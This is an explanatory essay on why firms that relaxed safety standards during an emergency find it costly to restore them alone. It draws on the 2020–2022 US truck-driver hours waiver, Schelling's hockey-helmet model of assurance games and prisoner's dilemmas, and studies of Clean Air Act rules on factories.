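# The competitive cost of restoring relaxed safety standards alone

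## What happens when every rival has worked under relaxed safety rules

Governments sometimes suspend or weaken a safety rule because of an emergency such as a war or a pandemic, and firms sometimes weaken their own safety practices because they are racing one another. In both cases, customers come to expect quicker delivery, prices move toward the cost of working under the looser standard, and managers plan staffing around it. A firm that returns to the old rule alone has to compete with rivals that still set their prices and delivery times according to the relaxed one. It may lose business to them even if most of the industry would like the old rule back, so the relaxed standard can remain after the emergency ends.

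Restoration means returning to the earlier safety standard or to one at least as strict. It is unilateral when one firm or state returns while its rivals keep the relaxed standard. It is coordinated when several rivals return together under an agreement, binding or not, and mandated when a law requires every competitor it covers to return.

A company that restores a relaxed safety standard alone faces two costs that are easy to confuse, the cost of compliance and a competitive penalty. Suppose the stricter standard means that a haulage company needs more drivers. Their wages are the cost of compliance. If every haulier has to hire more drivers, freight rates will probably rise to cover at least part of that cost. If only one haulier hires them, it pays the same wages and also incurs the competitive penalty of losing loads to cheaper rivals.

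### The suspension of truck drivers' hours limits, 2020–2022

American trucking went through a well-documented relaxation and restoration of safety rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day, after which they must take 10 hours off. The limits exist to prevent deaths caused by tired drivers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking safety, estimated in *Hours of Service of Drivers; Driver Rest and Sleep for Safe Operations* (2003) that drowsy or fatigued commercial drivers caused between 196 and 585 road deaths a year.

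On 13 March 2020, after the President declared a national emergency, FMCSA issued *Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23 No. 2020-002* (2020), which exempted carriers of relief supplies from the limits on drivers' hours and from many other federal trucking regulations. According to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Issues HOS Relief for Coronavirus Assistance*, FMCSA had never granted such relief nationwide. Earlier waivers had covered single regions after events such as hurricanes.

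FMCSA's *Expanded Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23 No. 2020-002* (2020), which extended the waiver in April 2020, covered medical supplies, masks and disinfectant, groceries for emergency restocking, the raw materials for all of these, fuel, refrigerant gases, and the equipment and people needed for quarantine and medical services. It excluded routine commercial deliveries and mixed loads to which a carrier had added a token quantity of relief goods to qualify. Drug and alcohol testing, licensing, insurance and speed limits stayed in force. Carriers still could not let anyone drive while fatigued, and they had to give any driver who asked for rest at least ten hours off. So FMCSA had waived the fixed limits on driving hours but kept a more general duty not to drive tired, which is much harder for a roadside inspector to check.

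The waiver was first meant to last weeks but lasted 31 months. The list of notices on FMCSA's COVID-19 page, together with the dates in FMCSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of an Approved Information Collection* (2022), shows at least a dozen extensions and amendments. By February 2022 the waiver covered "supplies to assist individuals impacted by the consequences of the COVID-19 pandemic", and guidance from FMCSA (2022) confirmed that these included even new cars and the parts to build them. The agency later tightened the terms, and a request for comments in the Federal Register (2022) shows that in its last months the waiver gave relief only from the maximum driving time, and only for six classes of goods, including livestock, vaccines, groceries and fuel.

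It ended for everyone at the same moment. FMCSA let the declaration expire at midnight on 15 October 2022, telling the trade magazine behind Land Line's *COVID-19 emergency declaration ends* (2022) that carriers' monthly reports and the industry's comments showed no further need for it. This was mandated restoration, and no carrier had to go first. (Strictly, the rule that came back was a little looser than the one FMCSA had suspended. In FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) the agency had meanwhile made permanent changes, including a wider exception for short-haul drivers and up to two more hours of driving window in bad conditions. The 11-hour limit itself survived.)

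### What a carrier on the old limits would have faced

Nothing in the waiver obliged a carrier to use the longer hours. A company could have kept to 11 hours throughout, but it would have risked delivering later than its rivals. As an illustration, a 700-mile grocery run at an average of 55 miles an hour takes about 12 hours and 45 minutes. A driver using the waiver could finish it in one stretch and rest at the other end. A driver on the normal limits would have to stop after 11 hours, about 95 miles short, and would arrive ten hours after the rival. The strict carrier could match the rival's time by putting two drivers in the cab, but it would have to pay both of them for the trip.

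Carriers' customers also reorganised to use the extra driving hours. *US truck shippers capitalizing on HOS relief* (2020), by the trade journalist William Cassidy, describes shippers that put more people on their loading docks and changed their purchasing. Some large food and beverage companies sent formal memos with the shipment papers so that drivers could prove to the police that the exemption covered them. Eric Lien of Arrive Logistics, a freight company, told Cassidy that shippers could now move goods outside the traditional hours and had some relief from a shortage of trucks. He also expected that capacity would have to shift again when the emergency passed, and that the transition would come at a cost. A shipper that has hired a night crew has a reason to prefer carriers whose trucks can arrive during that shift.

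This mechanism seems to have been fairly weak in trucking. On a 500-mile load, about nine hours of driving, the strict carrier and its rival would have arrived at the same time. In *FMCSA Extends COVID-19 Emergency Declaration for Trucking* (2020), Deborah Lockridge, an editor at Heavy Duty Trucking, reported a survey of fleets from the first weeks of the waiver. Only 5% of respondents were using the exemption extensively, and 27% were using it a little. About a quarter were not using it at all, and 42% said it did not apply to their business. Many of those who had passed it up did not need it, because their runs were short, they already used two-driver teams, or the empty roads that spring let them finish within the normal hours. Others cited safety and their liability after a crash. One did not want drivers to pick up habits that would be hard to break once the exemption ended.

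Werner Enterprises' trucks covered some three million miles a day, but its chief executive, Derek Leathers, told Lockridge that the company had used the exemption for roughly six shipments. Werner in effect kept to the old standard while the law let its rivals abandon it, and Leathers did not describe this as a sacrifice.

These are early figures, and later ones are hard to reconcile. According to Overdrive's *COVID-19 emergency hours of service declaration allowed to expire* (2022), almost a third of the magazine's readers were still using the waiver that year. But FMCSA, which began requiring carriers to report their use of the waiver in September 2021, received an average of only 477 reports a month over the next half-year. Either Overdrive's readers were unusual or many carriers did not report.

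Nobody appears to have measured what the strict carriers lost. Cassidy noted in April 2020 that there was no public way to track which drivers were working longer hours. Even for that year's permanent rule changes, Heavy Duty Trucking later reported very limited data comparing the safety of carriers that used the new provisions with that of carriers that did not. The most reasonable guess is that the penalty was small for the industry as a whole and fell mainly on long, single-driver runs carrying goods covered by the waiver. A strict carrier could also turn to freight outside the waiver, where every rival still had to obey the 11-hour limit, but a firm whose whole business falls under the relaxed standard does not have that option.

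### Firms, states and the race to the bottom

A trucking company that keeps the stricter hours alone bears any competitive penalty out of its own revenue, but a government can set the hours for every firm under its law. FMCSA was able to restore the driving limit in all fifty states on one night, and no American carrier lost ground to another by obeying. This is easy in trucking because a load going from Texas to Ohio has to travel on American roads. It is harder for a government whose manufacturers sell abroad. If its rule doesn't also bind their foreign competitors, the country can lose exports, factories and jobs.

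Governments engage in regulatory competition when they take other governments' rules into account in setting their own, in order to attract or keep business. One possible result is a race to the bottom, in which each government weakens its rule in answer to the others until all of them have weaker rules than they would have chosen together. Campaigners use the phrase more loosely. *Executive Order Embraces International Regulatory Race to the Bottom*, a post by the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, applied it to an order by President Obama on regulatory cooperation, which the group feared would lead US agencies to copy the weaker rules of trading partners. In the narrower sense, one country's concession starts a race only if others respond with concessions too. The trucking waiver doesn't fit that sense, because a single regulator relaxed the rule once, for every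 carrier, and later withdrew the relaxation. But an industry can end up with the same problem either way, because whoever returns to the stricter rule first does so alone.

Economists disagree about how often countries race to relax their standards. In *International Trade and Domestic Regulation* (2009), Robert Staiger and Alan Sykes observed that formal models of trade and regulation suggest such a race is possible, while disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) centre on complaints that a country's rules are too strict. Their explanation is that a large country whose trade agreements limit its tariffs may have an incentive to use product standards against imports instead.

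Emma Aisbett of the Australian National University and Magdalene Silberberger looked for evidence of both tendencies. In a 2020 summary of their model, the university said that when an industry's profits suffer, its government becomes more likely to adjust health, safety or environmental standards in the industry's favour. One possible reason is loss aversion, people's tendency to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. A declining industry may lobby harder than it would for an equivalent gain, and voters may give its troubles more weight when they vote.

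*Tariff liberalization and product standards* (Aisbett and Silberberger, 2021) tested the idea on trade. When a country cuts its tariffs, its producers face more competition from imports, which squeezes their profits. The study used yearly data, by country and industry, on changes in food-safety and animal and plant health measures that WTO members had notified to the organisation. The effect of trade pressure depended on whether domestic producers stood to gain or lose from a change in the standard. In most countries the dominant response was regulatory chill, or downward pressure on standards, which often meant that stricter rules were never introduced. Where producers could adapt to stricter standards relatively cheaply, governments seemed to race to the top. Tariff cuts therefore pushed countries' standards further apart.

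This supports part of the claim about relaxed standards. Governments appear to bend safety rules when their industries are losing money, and emergencies often cause such losses. An official who proposes restoring a rule at that point is asking a weakened industry to accept another loss. However, the test concerned import competition, not emergencies. According to ANU's account, Aisbett extended the argument to COVID-19, citing the Trump administration's rollback of clean-car rules and the approval of more coal mining under Sydney's drinking-water catchment. The data did not cover either example. The finding about cheap adaptation suggests that a government whose firms can meet the stricter standard at low cost may want to restore it early, and may even hope that foreign rivals struggle to follow.

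### How to recognise the trap

A relaxed standard can persist for reasons that have little to do with rivals. Firms may think the old rule was pointless. Their staff may have settled into new habits, as one fleet in the 2020 survey feared. Or the regulator may be favouring an industry in trouble. If fear of competitors is the cause, firms are likely to decline to restore the standard alone but accept, or even ask for, a rule that binds them all. A firm that thinks the rule is useless will oppose it whether it binds one firm or all of them, and a firm that does not fear its rivals will not wait for them to restore the standard.

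FMCSA invited comments in September 2022 and received 379, and Lockridge summarised the main positions in *FMCSA Proposes More Narrow Scope for Emergency Waivers* (2022). Many drivers and small carriers wanted to keep the flexibility. The owner of a family firm in Illinois wrote that it had run many exempt loads without an accident and that drivers should decide for themselves when to stop. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, argued that FMCSA knew of only two crashes under the waiver and should loosen the hours rules further. Two is a very low number, but it depends on carriers having reported their own crashes, and it is weak evidence about risk without a count of the miles driven under the waiver. FMCSA conceded that it had no information showing that emergency exemptions had harmed road safety. These commenters preferred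 the relaxed standard and would have preferred it whatever their competitors did.

The American Trucking Associations, the main trade body for trucking companies, took the other side and asked FMCSA to let the waiver lapse for everyone. In a comment quoted by CDLLife, a news site for truckers, it wrote that most of its members no longer felt a need for the relief and worried that others might use it "to circumvent the hours-of-service regulations". This is partial evidence of a competitive cost, because the trade body wanted a rule that binds all carriers and complained about rivals.

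The public record does not follow individual firms closely enough to establish the other half, that members went on using the longer hours because their competitors did. Werner had barely used the waiver. A company in that position has a different motive for wanting the waiver gone, since ending it takes an advantage away from others at no cost to the company. Requests for a common rule are therefore weak evidence when they come only from firms that already comply.

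The association also joined the owner-operators in objecting when FMCSA proposed that December to cut the automatic relief in regional emergencies from 30 days to five, according to FreightWaves' *Why do carriers and shippers oppose FMCSA's emergency waiver changes*. The agency settled on 14 days, which the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), the inspectors' organisation, still thought might be too short for droughts and wildfires. So the larger carriers seem to have objected to a waiver that was no longer needed, not to relaxed rules in general.

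It also matters whether a firm could lose anything by making the request. A firm risks little by calling for a binding rule when no legislature or regulator is likely to write one, and it can carry on as before in the meantime. The American Trucking Associations made its request when FMCSA had a decision to make within weeks, and any member still relying on the longer hours would have lost them.

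## Why a firm that wants the stricter rule will not adopt it alone

A firm that asks for a binding safety rule may be sincere even if it still works under the relaxed one. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), starting with the example of professional hockey players who went without helmets.

Schelling took the example from a 1969 *Newsweek* report. Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had suffered a terrible head injury from a hockey stick, and the magazine asked why players still didn't wear helmets. One unnamed player admitted that it was foolish not to wear one but said, "I don't—because the other guys don't." He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. The magazine also cited vanity, fear of ridicule, and a belief that helmets put players at a disadvantage. Don Awrey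 was so shaken by the sight of Green that he announced he would start wearing a helmet, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he didn't.

A Taipei Times column from the month Schelling won the Nobel prize explains the competitive advantage of playing without a helmet. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or intimidate his opponents, which improves his team's chance of winning. Once the opponents take theirs off too, neither team has an advantage and everyone is more likely to get hurt.

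The column also claims that players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots, but it doesn't identify a ballot, and Schelling's paper relies on the one player in *Newsweek*. Some players disliked helmets. Danny Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* quotes Doug Wilson of the Chicago Blackhawks as saying in 1979 that he thought he played better without one. So hockey illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence that most players were caught in it.

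### Schelling's curves

Schelling's model covers choices between two options, such as a strict and a relaxed safety standard, where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each option. He graphed the payoff against the number of other people who choose the strict standard, with one curve for a person who chooses the strict standard and another for a person who chooses the relaxed one. The payoff can be money, time, limbs or anything else people care about.

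Suppose the relaxed curve lies above the strict curve everywhere, so that each person does better relaxed, however many others are strict. Suppose also that both curves rise to the right, because everyone benefits from other people's strictness, and that the right end of the strict curve is higher than the left end of the relaxed curve. The result is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which everyone would be better off if all were strict than if all were relaxed, but each person acting alone chooses to be relaxed.

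Schelling focused on *k*, the size of the smallest group that gains by being strict together while everyone else stays relaxed. Its members do better than they would if everyone were relaxed. They still resent the outsiders, who do even better because they benefit from the group's restraint without sharing it. If *k* equals the whole population, an agreement is worth signing only if everyone signs it.

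The curves can also cross, so that a person does better relaxed when few others are strict but better strict when many are. Economists call this an assurance game. It has two equilibria, meaning states that nobody wants to be the only one to leave. Everyone is strict in one and relaxed in the other. The share of strict people at which the curves cross is the tipping share. People drift toward relaxed practice below that share and toward strict practice above it.

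People in an assurance game can get stuck in the worse state, each waiting for the others to switch, but if they reach the better state, it holds without enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, the better state doesn't hold on its own. Schelling wrote that people then need coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. He thought whether the better state could hold on its own mattered more than whether the situation met the exact definition of a prisoner's dilemma.

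### The same industry with two different numbers

The difference is easier to see with invented figures. Let *x* be the share of a firm's rivals that are strict. A strict firm gains 5 from having fewer accidents and claims, and pays 3 to comply. It also loses business to relaxed rivals, which costs it 4 if every rival is relaxed, nothing if every rival is strict, and 4(1 − *x*) in general. Its payoff is therefore 5 − 3 − 4(1 − *x*), or 4*x* − 2. A relaxed firm gets *Gx*, where *G* is what it earns from the business strict rivals lose when all its rivals are strict.

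If rivals didn't matter, every firm would choose the strict standard, because the safety benefit exceeds the cost of compliance by 2. In that sense each firm wants the stricter rule. The table shows what happens when rivals do matter.

| Share of rivals that are strict | Strict firm | Relaxed firm, *G* = 1 | Relaxed firm, *G* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| Two-thirds | ⅔ | ⅔ | 2⅔ |
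| All | 2 | 1 | 4 |

With either value of *G*, each firm gets 2 if all are strict and 0 if all are relaxed, and a firm that restores the standard alone gets −2. A manager who looked only at the loss from going first would see no difference between the two industries.

The two cases differ in what a firm does when its rivals are already strict. With *G* = 1, relaxing lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, so it stays strict. The payoff curves cross at *x* = 2/3, and the industry is in an assurance game. With *G* = 4, relaxing raises its payoff from 2 to 4. Relaxing is better by exactly 2 at every value of *x*, so the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma. The change from one game to the other happens at *G* = 2.

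*G* reflects how much of the value that strict firms lose goes to relaxed firms. Relaxed firms gain all of it when *G* is 4 but only a quarter when *G* is 1. They may, for example, be short of capacity or have to cut their prices to win the new customers. So the more easily rivals can profit from the business a strict firm gives up, the more likely the industry is to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

A group of firms can be large enough to gain from being strict together but still too small to last. If eight of 13 equal firms agree to be strict and *G* = 1, each member has seven strict rivals out of twelve and gets ⅓, up from 0 when everyone was relaxed. But it would get about 0.58 by quietly leaving. If ten firms agree, each gets 1 and would get only ¾ by leaving, and the three outsiders would do better by joining. With *G* = 4, the ten members still get 1 each, but any one of them could get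 3 by leaving.

### What a temporary waiver does

Suppose every firm is strict and the government suspends the rule because of an emergency. With *G* = 1, the suspension alone gives no firm a reason to relax, since a firm that relaxed on its own would lose 1. But the emergency may force some firms to relax because their staff are ill or orders have surged, and others may relax because they expect their rivals to. Once more than a third of its rivals are relaxed, a firm does better by relaxing too, and the industry ends up in the state where every firm gets 0.

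The end of the emergency doesn't reverse this. Even if conditions are exactly as they were before, the first firm to return to the stricter rule would still get −2. The standard would return if each firm had a believable assurance that more than two-thirds of its rivals would be strict too. A trade body might provide this by naming a date and collecting signatures, because firms that expect the others to keep their word have no reason to break their own. A temporary law would also work, and the government could later repeal it without losing the standard, provided nothing else pushed the share of strict firms back below two-thirds.

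With *G* = 4, a firm has the same reason to relax even if it is certain that all its rivals will be strict, and its rivals know this. Only an expected penalty above 2 changes its choice, so if inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 8. Suspending the law even briefly removes the only thing keeping firms strict, and any firm that can relax quickly gains by doing so at once. Yet each firm could sincerely vote to restore the penalty, because all of them would then be strict, none would pay it, and each would get 2 instead of 0.

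While the law is in force and everyone obeys it, an outside observer cannot tell an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. The regulator may find out which one it faces only by suspending the rule. Hockey is unusual in providing such a test.

### The helmet rule and its suspension

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory from the 1979–80 season, but only for new players. *Helmet Holdouts* (Sal Barry, 2019) reports that any player who had signed his first professional contract before 1 June 1979 could opt out by signing a waiver. About 30% of players had gone without a helmet the season before. *A No-Bucket List* (Hockey Blog In Canada, 2015) reproduces the league's three-page list of players who opted out. The New York Islanders submitted 37 names, including some goaltenders, while Quebec submitted two. Since 37 is far more than a team can use in a game, some of these players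 probably signed only to keep the option of playing without a helmet.

The number of players without helmets then fell as they retired or changed their minds, and about ten were left after ten years. The last, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. The NHL had avoided a fight with its existing players, but it waited 18 years for full compliance. This method depends on careers being short. Companies have no similar limit on how long they operate, so exempting existing firms from a restored rule could give them a lasting advantage over new ones.

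In August 1992 the league's governors voted to make helmets optional for everyone (*NHL keeps on punching*, The StarPhoenix, 1992). They wanted television viewers to recognise the players, according to The Hockey News' *The NHL's five most memorable gimmicks from the 1990s*. Five veterans were still playing without helmets under the old exemption. In two seasons only one more player, Greg Smyth of the Calgary Flames, took his off in regular games. Barry (2018), in *Greg Smyth Was One of Hockey's Last Helmetless Players*, accepts Smyth's recollection that he put it back on after ten games, although a newspaper at the time reported three. Brett Hull, one of the league's stars, went without a helmet in the 1993 All-Star Game but said it was too dangerous to do so in the regular season. The league then reinstated the rule.

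If hockey had still been a prisoner's dilemma in 1992, players should have started taking off their helmets as soon as the rule allowed it, but almost nobody did. This fits an assurance game in which players had settled on wearing helmets, but they may instead have come to prefer helmets whatever their opponents wore. Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet* describes how helmets had become much lighter and stronger. Bob Nicholson of the Canadian Amateur Hockey Association told The StarPhoenix that children had to wear them from the age of six and felt that they were part of their equipment. About 70% of players already wore helmets before the mandate, so it's doubtful that most of the league was in a prisoner's dilemma even in 1979.

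Referees are a useful comparison because they have no opponents to lose to. The Hockey News' *The last NHL officials to work without helmets* says helmets became compulsory for officials in 1988–89, again with an exemption for men already working. One of them, McGeough, worked without one until a new labour agreement in 2006 required helmets for all. Competition can't explain his choice, so comfort or habit probably does. Randy Carlyle, who played 1,055 regular-season games bareheaded, also attributed going without a helmet to habit.

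Rivals' behaviour did affect some players, in a way that Schelling's curves leave out. After a concussion in 1987, the defenseman Brad Marsh wore a helmet for the rest of the season, and he told Barry that he had never taken so many dirty hits. He took it off because the game felt safer without it. Smyth also thought that opponents may have kept their sticks down when he was bareheaded. If they were right, opponents played more roughly against players in helmets, which removed part of the helmet's benefit.

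Wise and Scott simulated the combined effect of players' influence on one another and the mandate for newcomers, then compared the results with helmet use in footage of real games. Helmets eventually took over in both the model and the league, but real use fluctuated much more widely along the way. Peer influence and the mandate together therefore seem to explain the league's eventual switch to helmets better than the fluctuations that preceded it.

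The mandate may also have removed a reason for not wearing a helmet. Schelling pointed out that people may see someone who chooses to wear a helmet as cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A rule can therefore change the payoffs as well as punish those who break it.

### Firms that differ in cost or size

Schelling's basic model assumes that everyone faces the same payoffs. He later relaxed this assumption by ranking people according to how many others must be strict before they prefer to be strict themselves. These differences can help a standard return. In an industry of ten firms, one might restore the standard whatever the others do, a second might need one strict rival, a third might need two, and so on up to nine. The first firm's decision then leads the other nine to follow in turn. But if the second firm needs two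 strict rivals instead of one, the process stops after the first firm, even though average support for the standard in a survey would be almost the same.

The return to a stricter standard can also stop partway. In one of Schelling's examples, the share of people who voluntarily choose the strict option settles at 40%, although a group of up to 80% could gain from a binding agreement. If only some firms restore the standard, that does not prove the others think it useless.

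A dominant firm can gain by restoring the standard alone because it can't lose custom to itself. Schelling treated a person with twice the usual influence and sensitivity as a coalition of two, and a large company can be treated the same way. Suppose one firm has 60% of an industry and *G* = 4. If it becomes strict while all its small rivals stay relaxed, each part of its business gets about 4 × 0.6 − 2 = 0.4, compared with 0 before. It therefore gains, even though equal firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The small rivals gain more, 2.4 each, and have no reason to follow. With *G* = 1 and a share of 70%, the dominant firm's move would take the industry past the tipping share, and the small firms would follow.

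A dominant firm's size can make restraint worthwhile, but only if it keeps its market share. It may lose that share if new firms with relaxed standards can enter freely or small ones can expand. Schelling similarly argued that when enough other whaling boats hunt without limit, the restrained boats cannot do better by holding back, however many there are.

### When rivals or customers can't see the standard

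Schelling mostly assumed that people could see what others had chosen, and he warned that this was "often an especially easy" case. A firm that can't see its rivals' practices has to guess. With *G* = 1, suppose 80% of its rivals are strict but it believes that only 60% are. It expects 0.4 from being strict and 0.6 from being relaxed, so it relaxes. If it had known the true share, it would have stayed strict, for a payoff of 1.2 instead of 0.8. If enough firms make this mistake, their low estimate becomes correct. Publishing inspection results could prevent this without any fine. Schelling similarly noted that reliable checks for concealed weapons might help even where nobody could ban the weapons.

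With *G* = 4, publicity among rivals is not enough, but to impose fines, inspectors still have to identify individual offenders, which they can't do from an industry average. Some standards are only partly visible. Anyone in the arena can see whether a player is wearing a helmet, but not how well it protects him, and MacTavish maintained that the light Jofa helmets some players wore were no better than nothing. The Washington Times (2000) reported that the league and the players' union negotiated for years before agreeing in 1996 to require certified helmets with at least five-eighths of an inch of padding. They still exempted older players such as Wayne Gretzky, who preferred lighter helmets.

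Customers who can recognise safety may pay more for it. Suppose a strict firm earns a premium worth 1. With *G* = 1, this lowers the tipping share from two-thirds to one-third, so a much smaller group of firms can start the return to the strict standard. With *G* = 4, the same premium changes no firm's choice by itself, but it halves the penalty needed to hold the standard. A premium above 2 solves the problem in both industries, because a firm then gains even if it restores the standard alone.

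The premium depends on customers seeing the difference and caring about it. A grocery shopper doesn't know how long the truck driver had been at the wheel. The shippers who hired extra dock workers during the pandemic waiver probably knew more, but they wanted the faster delivery.

### When firms meet again

So far each firm has chosen only once, but real firms compete year after year and can punish a rival later. Take *G* = 4 and suppose that all the firms start out strict, but each will relax for good once it sees another do so. A firm that relaxes first gets 4 that year and nothing afterward, instead of 2 every year. If it values a payoff next year at a fraction *d* of the same payoff this year, staying strict forever is worth 2/(1 − *d*). This is at least 4 whenever *d* is at least one half, so a moderately patient firm stays strict without any law.

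Slow detection weakens the threat. If rivals take two years to notice, the offender earns 4 in both years, and *d* must be at least about 0.71. Carrying out the threat also hurts the firms that do it. In a large industry they may prefer to overlook a single small offender, which makes the next offence more tempting.

Firms that care about future years can maintain a strict standard more easily than they can restore one. If every firm is relaxed and expects the others to stay that way, a firm that restores the strict standard alone loses 2 this year and can expect to lose 2 every year after. Repetition therefore makes a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, because either standard can now last. Firms in the worse, relaxed state need some reason to believe that enough rivals will move with them and keep watching one another afterwards. Even that assurance has little effect on a firm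 that gives later years almost no weight, such as one close to bankruptcy or an AI developer that expects to win a race outright.

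## How large the cost of going first has been

Firms seldom volunteer to be stricter than their rivals, and those that do are probably the ones that lose least by it. Werner barely needed the longer driving hours, so its experience is weak evidence of what a carrier with long single-driver runs would lose. Better evidence comes from rules that applied to some competitors and not others for reasons outside the firms' control. No study of this kind seems to cover firms returning to a standard that was relaxed in an emergency, but existing studies measure the cost of being stricter than rivals, which a firm restoring the standard alone would also face.

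A strict firm can fall behind its competitors in several ways. Its unit cost may rise because it pays for equipment and staff that make nothing it can sell. It may produce less per week, as when a driver has to stop after 11 hours. It may reach the market late because a new product or factory needs a longer review, and by then customers may have signed with someone else. Investors may also build the next factory where the rule is looser, so a strict region loses business over many years even if no existing plant cuts its output. These effects overlap, since a slower plant spreads its rent over fewer goods, which raises its unit cost.

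Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, modelled how complying with regulation affects unit cost. Suppose a plant employs labour *L* and capital *K*, but uses only a fraction *m* of the labour and *n* of the capital to make its product. The rest goes into compliance, such as running a device that cleans exhaust gas. Output is *A*(*mL*)ᵅ(*nK*)¹⁻ᵅ, where *A* stands for the plant's technology and α for the weight of labour in production. The plant still pays for all of *L* and *K*, so its measured productivity falls as *m* and *n* fall, and its unit cost rises in inverse proportion. If compliance takes up 4% of both labour and capital, productivity falls by 4% and each unit costs about 4.2% more to make.

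### Factories under stricter air rules

The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act led to federal limits on four common pollutants: carbon monoxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and airborne particles. A county whose air exceeded a limit was in "nonattainment", and plants there that emitted the pollutant faced stricter rules than plants in cleaner counties. To make a large investment, they had to install the most effective control equipment. From 1977 they also had to offset any new emissions with a cut elsewhere in the county. Two paper mills with the same customers could therefore face different standards if only one was in a nonattainment county.

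Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, used this difference to study 1.75 million plant observations from five censuses of manufacturing between 1967 and 1987. He compared emitters with other plants in the same county, with plants in the same industry elsewhere, and with themselves in periods when their county's status was different, so that a recession in Pittsburgh or a slump in steel would not be mistaken for an effect of the air rules. The table gives his estimates of what emitters in nonattainment counties lost over the first 15 years, relative to emitters in cleaner counties, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

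| Pollutant | Jobs | Output, billions of 1987 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | −119,100 (−183,500 to −54,600) | −25.7 (−41.5 to −9.8) |
| Ozone | −423,400 (−677,400 to −169,400) | −40.5 (−100.0 to 19.0) |
| Sulphur dioxide | 800 (−55,800 to 57,400) | −1.5 (−13.0 to 10.0) |
| Particles | −50,200 (−148,500 to 48,200) | −7.6 (−23.5 to 8.2) |
| All four | −591,900 (−1,065,200 to −118,400) | −75.3 (−178.0 to 27.4) |

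The total job loss, 3.4% of American manufacturing employment, is distinguishable from zero, but the interval is very wide. The estimated losses of output and of capital ($37 billion) are less certain because both intervals include zero. The effect on individual plants could be much larger. Over five years, employment at a carbon monoxide emitter under the strict rules grew by about 16 percentage points less than it otherwise would have, and output by about 15 points less.

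A county might exceed the limits because its factories had just boomed, in which case their growth would probably have slowed anyway. Greenstone controlled for earlier growth and got similar results. He also found losses among plants that stayed open throughout a period, so new plants choosing cleaner counties can't explain the whole effect.

Greenstone, List and Syverson used nearly 1.2 million plant observations from 1972 to 1993 to estimate how the strict rules affected productivity. Among polluting plants that survived, productivity fell by about 2.6%. This probably understates the loss, because the worst-affected plants may have closed and because the data record revenue, which holds up if a plant raises its prices. Correcting for both problems raised the estimate to 4.8%. The cost was about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits. Picker (2013) reports in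 *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* that the effects of one year's designation were still detectable two years later.

Economists have recently questioned when these losses occurred. Before 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified whole regions rather than individual counties, and earlier researchers had inferred each county's status from pollution monitors. Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, repeated the analysis with the official designations. They found no significant effect on employment in polluting industries between 1969 and 1976, but a relative loss of about 500,000 jobs, close to Greenstone's figure, between 1978 and 1988.

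The change in 1978 may partly reflect how many fewer counties were under the strict rules. In 1972 the EPA had put 2,069 counties, about two-thirds of the total, in nonattainment for particles, but in 1978 it put only 433 there. A plant under the strict rules now had many more competitors outside them, which should increase any competitive penalty. But Congress had also just tightened the rules with the emission offsets and tougher equipment standards, so it isn't possible to separate the two explanations.

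Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, followed plants for longer and found larger effects. Over twenty years, employment at plants in nonattainment counties fell by 26% relative to plants elsewhere, and sales fell by 30%. Many plants closed. For particles alone, the implied job loss was more than 200,000, about four times what Greenstone's estimates imply. The loss grew partly because existing plants could often carry on as before but faced the strict rules when they wanted to expand, so a short study would miss much of it.

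This is a working paper, and some of its pooled estimates are provisional. It also uses pollution monitors to identify 274 strict counties in the early 1970s, a practice Cropper and colleagues question. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, since Cropper and colleagues think regulators concentrated on the dirtiest counties within each region.

### Why a firm and a country count the loss differently

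Suppose two mills in the same country each sell 100 tonnes of paper. A stricter rule applies to one of them, and customers move 10 tonnes of orders to the other. The strict mill now sells 90 tonnes and its rival 110, so the gap between them is 20 tonnes, although the strict mill has lost only 10 and national sales haven't changed. Greenstone warned that his method could double count in this way. If all the lost production had moved to cleaner counties, his method would overstate the strict counties' loss by a factor of two, and there would be no national loss.

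A firm deciding whether to go first can't net out the loss in this way, because it loses an order whether the order goes to an American rival or abroad. Relative comparisons therefore capture what matters to the firm, but how much of the gap it should count depends on its aim. A mill that wants profit should count the 10 tonnes it lost, while a firm in a race, where its distance from the next competitor matters most, should count all 20.

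Curtis and colleagues used a model of trade between American regions to divide the gap in sales into losses at plants under the strict rules and growth at plants outside them. The strict plants sold 8.7% less and the others sold 5.1% more, so losses made up about 60% of the gap. Nationally, the rules raised prices in the affected industries by about 2% and prevented about 10,500 pollution deaths a year. A government can weigh those lives against the higher prices, but the owner of a strict mill loses orders and earns hardly anything from the benefit.

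A firm that adopts the strict standard alone would be worse off than these plants in one respect, because it can expect little help from higher prices. About two-thirds of the industries' employment was in nonattainment counties, so costs rose for a large part of the market and prices rose too. In the model, higher costs alone would have cut sales in those counties by about 11%, and changes in where companies kept plants took away another 3%. Higher prices then restored about 6%.

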